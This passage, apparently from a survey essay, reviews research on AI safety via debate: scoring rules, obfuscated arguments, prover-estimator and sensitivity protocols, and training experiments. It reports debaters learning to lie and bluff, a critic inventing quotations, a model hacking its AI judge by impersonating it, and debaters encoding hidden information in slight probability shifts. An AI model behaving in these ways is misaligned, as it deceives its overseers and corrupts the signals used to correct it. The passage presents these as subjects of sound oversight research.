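With a penalty of 1, this equals p, which is positive whenever there is any chance of getting the last word. At p = 0.1, the lie is worth +0.1 with a penalty of 1 and −0.8 with a penalty of 2, so conceding is better under the larger penalty. A penalty of 2 is enough as long as p is below one half and the opponent always refutes the lie.

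Since points add up over the debate, a debater who has already lied gains nothing by defending the lie. If the judge instead picked one winner at the end, the debater would have a strong reason to keep defending it. Demski's judge can also give an honest opinion throughout training, and the debaters get feedback after every turn. Demski also sees an advantage in both debaters being able to be honest. If researchers learned to detect deliberate lying inside an AI system, they could penalise the lying without punishing the debater that had to defend a false answer.

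The drawback is that the judge can't rely on a large computation without checking it. Demski's argument therefore supports using debate only for problems like those in NP, whose answers the judge can check directly. It doesn't support using debate to find the sum of a million numbers when the judge can only add two at a time.

### Zero-sum rewards and Shah's objection

Vojtěch Kovařík, who had built the model of debate with Carey, had argued that debate needs zero-sum rewards. He imagined a debater who sees a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but add a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will speak up if a confused judge declares a draw, but may keep quiet if confusion makes both debaters lose. Kovařík thought that almost any rewards that aren't zero-sum would create a similar conflict between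 exposing flaws and protecting the debaters' combined reward.

Demski's game has this conflict. Every successful objection gives one debater 1 point and takes 2 from the other, so their combined score is highest if nobody objects. Demski compared the game to a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which either player can quit. He was less worried than Kovařík that the debaters would cooperate to avoid objections, because training that rewards each move only for its immediate effects teaches players to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. But he agreed that a debater who doubts its opponent's honesty has good reason to resign early.

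Suppose a debater could expose a lie, but if the debate continues, there is a 70% chance that its opponent answers with another convincing lie. At p = 0.1 and with a penalty of 2, the honest objection is worth 1 − 2 × 0.7 × 0.9 = −0.26, ignoring later turns, so the debater concedes and the first lie stands. With a penalty of 1, the objection would be worth +0.37. The larger penalty therefore discourages honest objections to lies as well as dishonest replies to the truth.

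Shah raised this case, and Demski agreed that it was really bad. Shah also doubted that ordinary zero-sum debate needed fixing. Demski had argued that a beaten debater would keep lying for a chance at the last word. Shah answered that continuing to lie helps only if the debater can always find another convincing lie. If convincing lies run out before the debate ends, the honest debater gets the last word and wins, and honesty is the only equilibrium.

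Changing the scores won't help if every argument, honest or dishonest, has a defeater that convinces the judge. The debaters then can't tell honest arguments from dishonest ones by how the arguments fare in the game. Any strategy that uses honest arguments has an equivalent that is at least sometimes dishonest, so no scoring based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only equilibrium.

Demski accepted this and added a note to his essay conceding he had little argument for non-zero-sum scoring. Such scoring helps only if dishonest debaters can argue forever, and in that case debate has bigger problems. Shah gave up a separate claim, that Demski's assumption about defeaters implies a form of factored cognition. Demski's counterexample was the question of what Plato ate two days before he met Socrates. Even if the answer is fish, no argument can show it, and the assumption about defeaters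 doesn't change that.

Demski kept a weaker hope, which Shah found reasonable. Even if a convincing lie always exists, it may be harder to find than an honest reply. Debaters might then become honest during training and stay honest, because a small change would make them lie badly, and they would have to learn to lie well in a single step to benefit. Demski admitted that it would be hard to gain confidence in this, and said that spelling out the argument had somewhat lowered his faith in debate.

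One commenter thought the opposite might be true, since explaining what is wrong with a misleading argument often takes longer than making it. OpenAI's free-form physics debates give this some support. The honest debaters understood the questions but couldn't reliably win, although the rules also made it unusually easy to change the subject.

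## Later judging rules and training experiments

OpenAI's human debates had exposed many tricks dishonest debaters could use, and the team had found rules against most of them. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described two problems, one with probabilities and one with long arguments, and they could fix only the first.

### Scoring probabilities

An honest debater often has to say that something is only probably true. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true. The honest debater says 98% and its opponent says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever gave the better answer, the opponent wins whenever the claim turns out to be true, which is 98% of the time. Debaters trained to win will therefore learn to exaggerate.

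The fix is a proper scoring rule, which gives debaters their highest expected score when they state the probability they actually believe. The logarithmic score is one example. Each debater receives the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what turned out to be the case. The expected scores are

honest: 0.98 × ln 0.98 + 0.02 × ln 0.02 ≈ −0.098

overconfident: 0.98 × ln 0.9999 + 0.02 × ln 0.0001 ≈ −0.184.

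Scores closer to zero are better, and the honest debater now does better on average. The overconfident debater still does better 98 times out of 100, but only by about 0.02 each time, and it does worse by 5.3 the other two times. This works only if training maximises the expected score rather than the chance of winning.

This improves the training signal, which was one of Demski's conditions, but it demands a lot from the judge. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out honest physics arguments in which the debaters' probabilities for the final claims differed by at most four percentage points. The judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

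### Flaws that nobody can find

The problem without a fix was obfuscated arguments, which are long false arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate. Barnes and Christiano illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two large primes. The honest debater says that the number isn't prime, and supports this with a test that can show a number isn't prime without factoring it, along with a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 is prime. It picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none between X and the square root of RSA-2048. The claim can stop at the square root because the smaller factor can't be larger than that.

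The honest debater knows that one of these two claims is false, but not which one. If it could always tell, it could keep narrowing the range until it had factored the number. The dishonest debater can likewise say that some step in the proof must be wrong but that it can't tell which. Every step in the proof is correct, but so is almost every step in the false argument, so the judge would have to check a huge number of steps to tell the two apart.

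Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in a short proof is much easier than factoring RSA-2048, so the failure to find one is stronger evidence. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and those arguments were harder to tell from honest ones.

In general, a debater can defend a false claim F by picking a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then claiming both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. Splitting each of them in a similar way gives four claims, one of which is false. After ten rounds, only one of the 1,024 claims is false, so a random challenge has about a one in a thousand chance of finding it.

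This undermines the inference that the addition game relied on. The opponent wants to challenge the false claim but can't find it, so its failure to challenge a claim is no longer evidence that the claim is true. Christiano's depth rule has the same problem, because a false claim can survive every challenge the debate allows. A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. According to a reply, an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many physics problems, and the expert may be unable to justify it to a layperson.

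This makes Demski's condition that truthful play should be an equilibrium harder to meet, because an honest debater may know the right answer and still be unable to beat a liar. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with that power, which is a much weaker result than the PSPACE one.

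### Announcing the rule in advance

A judge can also learn from which true arguments a debater is able to produce. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of a politician who wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage coincided with higher or lower productivity. Two economists argue opposite sides. One has 32 supporting cases and the other has 8, but the politician has time to check only four from each. Both can produce four good cases, so an honest judge who looks only at the cases is left at even odds.

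The politician can do better by announcing an arbitrary preference beforehand, such as one for countries with seven letters in their names. This helps because the economist with 32 cases is more likely to have some that fit.

In the full version, the judge randomly marks about 0.45% of all possible four-case bundles as favoured for each side. The economist with 32 cases can form 35,960 bundles, about 162 of which are favoured, while the economist with 8 cases can form only 70, usually with no favoured ones. A favoured bundle beats an ordinary one. If both economists present favoured bundles, the judge picks the side it randomly chose in advance for that pair. The economist with about 162 favoured bundles can nearly always find one that wins, so the judge identifies the better-supported side more than 99.99% of the time.

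The economists must know the rule beforehand and believe that the judge will stick to it; otherwise they have no reason to look for favoured bundles. The 99.99% figure also requires each economist to know which cases the other has. If they don't know this, the judge can rank all the bundles at random and let the higher-ranked one win. The error rate is then at most 70/(70 + 35,960), or about 0.2%. In both versions the judge knows what situations are possible and how likely each is, and a false case loses immediately.

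Heckett and Conitzer also prove that deciding whether a perfect rule exists for a given list of possible situations is NP-complete, so no known method answers the question quickly in every case. A very good rule can still be easy to find, as it is here when one side has many more arguments than the other.

The result shows that a judge can make the better-supported side win in equilibrium even when the arguments look equally good. But the politician's rule does not easily meet Demski's condition that a person should be able to follow the strategy. Written out in full, the rule is a table with about 65 million rows and 65 million columns. The politician also has to reward a feature that everyone knows is irrelevant.

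### Betting on probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) designed a game in which the honest debater doesn't have to find the flaw. They first published the paper in 2025 and corrected an error in its main theorem in July 2026.

One debater, the prover, answers the question and splits its argument into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, only states how likely the sub-claims are to be true, separately and in combination. The prover then picks a sub-claim, says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and splits that sub-claim further. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges one small claim.

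The prover's reward is the size of the estimator's error if the prover correctly names the direction of that error, and minus that amount if it doesn't. The estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's.

| The prover says 90% is | Reward if the human finds the claim true | Reward if the human finds it false |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Too high | −0.1 | +0.9 |

If 90% is accurate, the prover expects to gain nothing from either option. Earlier rounds have no human verdict, so the rules compare the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the sub-claims. The stakes rise each round, so the human verdict at the end counts most. The prover may also get a reward at the start, and its chance of getting one rises with the probability the estimator assigns to its answer.

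In the RSA-2048 debate, the estimator can give each of the two false-looking claims a 50% probability and say that they can't both be true. The dishonest prover could gain only by knowing which range contains the factor. If neither debater can find the flaw, the estimator wins.

However, an estimator could also defeat a true argument by slightly underestimating the probabilities of many sub-claims. The guarantee for an honest prover therefore covers only stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. Suppose an argument concludes that most studies find that a drug works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ = 4. If an argument needs all 100 of its steps to be right, ρ = 100. True arguments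 that are too unstable lose, because the judge can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones.

The honest prover must also know the answers to its own sub-claims. Under these conditions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the prover answers nearly all questions correctly in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where the prover chooses a strategy first and the estimator finds the best reply. The estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover if there are few sub-claims per round. With more sub-claims, the computing power it needs grows exponentially.

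### Testing how sensitive an argument is

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler game for the same class of problems. The first debater splits its claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true or false. If the second debater shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in the sub-claims, the first debater loses immediately. Otherwise, the second debater picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities calculated from how the conclusion depends on each one, and the debate moves to that sub-claim. A human judges the last claim.

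Suppose the first debater says that a modelling assumption is justified because two thirds of published papers support it. As with the drug studies, if most papers don't support it, at least a quarter of the first debater's claims about supportive papers must be false. The second debater can therefore find a false claim at least 1/4 of the time by picking one at random, without knowing which are false. If the first debater had counted only 50 supportive papers out of 99, the second debater could win by pointing out that one mistake would overturn the conclusion.

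With d rounds, a single debate catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. For ρ = 4 and three rounds, this bound is 1/64, so the debate has to be run many times. Two hundred runs would catch a false answer about 96% of the time. Checking everything would mean checking about 970,000 claims if there were 99 papers or sub-claims at each step. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers.

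In the addition game, a total depends on both halves of the list, so ρ = 2. Under this method, a second debater that couldn't add would catch a false total for the eight-number list in as few as one debate out of eight. For a list of a million numbers, catching one might take about a million debates. The original game was far more efficient because the opponent could tell which half was wrong.

The main advantage over prover-estimator debate is that honesty is a dominant strategy, the best one whatever the opponent does. This holds for each individual question, while the earlier guarantee holds only on average. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. Dominance also helps with Demski's worry about the steps toward equilibrium, because an honest debater is rewarded even against an incompetent opponent. But the debater must be able to answer the sub-claims and find an argument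 that isn't too sensitive, which it may not manage early in training. A liar also loses only a small fraction of single debates, so the training signal could be weak unless debates are repeated many times.

Both proofs assume that the human judges the last claim correctly. They make the human's task much smaller, but they don't show that people can do it.

### Right verdicts and hidden messages

Even when the verdict is right, debaters have some freedom in how they argue. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study this freedom in an earlier form of debate, where one debater estimates a probability for each step of a long computation and the other can challenge any of these estimates. Nobody can estimate the probabilities exactly, so the rules allow small errors. A debater can exploit this allowance by shifting every estimate slightly upward if some hidden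 fact is true and slightly downward if it is false.

They prove that small enough shifts barely change the debater's chance of winning, but the information these shifts reveal about the hidden fact accumulates over the rounds. With shifts of size Δ over T rounds, this information grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until there is nothing left to reveal, so a debater who halves the shift needs about four times as many rounds to convey the same amount. In their example, a debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe but picks evidence that also suggests its maintenance was neglected. The proof concerns how much information the transcript contains, and doesn't establish that a judge would notice it or be influenced by it.

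Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent also challenge the average error over a window of recent rounds. With their settings, an honest debater defending a true claim wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater whose shifts are large enough for the window to detect wins less than 1% of the time. Longer windows catch smaller shifts but give the judge more work. The result complicates Demski's equilibrium condition, since a rule can reward the right answer and still let debaters slant their arguments with almost no penalty.

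### Training against an AI judge

The proofs don't establish what debaters would learn in practice. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training on an AI judge's verdicts. The model acted both as a generator, which solved a problem, and as a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether the generator's final answer was right. The generator's reward was the fraction of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining fraction.

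For comparison, they also trained the model on the judge's votes without a critic, and on the true answers. Without a critic, accuracy on unseen problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. The model had learned judge hacking, or winning the judge's approval without becoming more accurate. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments impersonating the judge or a critic. The judge's written responses eventually shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

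With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The difference in peak accuracy is small, but the stability is valuable because nobody can tell when to stop training without the true answers. The result is encouraging for Demski's condition about the training signal because the critic kept the judge's verdicts useful for longer.

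The critic didn't become honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on votes against them. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it wrote long critiques that won almost every debate, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training without such restrictions, but they acknowledge that a short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle error.

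In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie, comparing it to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. After training, they keep only the generator's first answer, so only that answer has to be right. This is a weaker goal than Demski's, since he wanted debaters to argue truthfully. Brown-Cohen and Kenton still see the critic's bold type, capital letters and claims of "catastrophic" flaws as one of the main problems left to solve.

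In a similar experiment from July 2026, accuracy rose while judge hacking got worse. The debaters used a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and the judge was a Llama model with 8 billion. The accuracy of the proposed solutions ended up between the results of training on the judge alone and training on true answers. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In the longer version of the debate, it first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the last turn, when the other debater could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Better solutions could still receive higher rewards than worse ones on average, which may be why accuracy kept rising. The results came from a single random seed, and Kenton and colleagues note that the debaters could already solve most of the problems before training.

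It is unclear how much training the critic matters. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, debate with an untrained critic did no better than having no critic. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, got a different result using a substitute for training that needs less compute. They sampled 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and favoured those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, choosing solutions this way without a critic made them less accurate, and adding a critic prevented this. Choosing stronger critiques gave no measurable further benefit. But they used only 28 questions in three domains, and a critic trained over many steps may find strategies that don't appear in 50 samples.

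### Weak and biased judges

Kenton and colleagues also made their judge weaker by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. The critic then often bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the generator had misread the problem. Letting the generator reply raised its accuracy a lot, to nearly what debate had achieved with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues found no measurable benefit from rebuttals when they tested debate without training. Rebuttals may be more useful in training, because the critic can learn to bluff and a rebuttal lets the generator expose the bluff.

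How an argument is presented can also sway people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 participants each judge one AI-written debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion. These tactics shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side accused the real culprit. The study was too small to show which tactics worked.

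Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so typical rhetoric might have less effect. But training would also select for whatever sways the judge, so the study is a reasonable test of Demski's concern about what human judges can manage. Participants earned an extra 50 cents for naming the right culprit, which gave them a reason to be careful.
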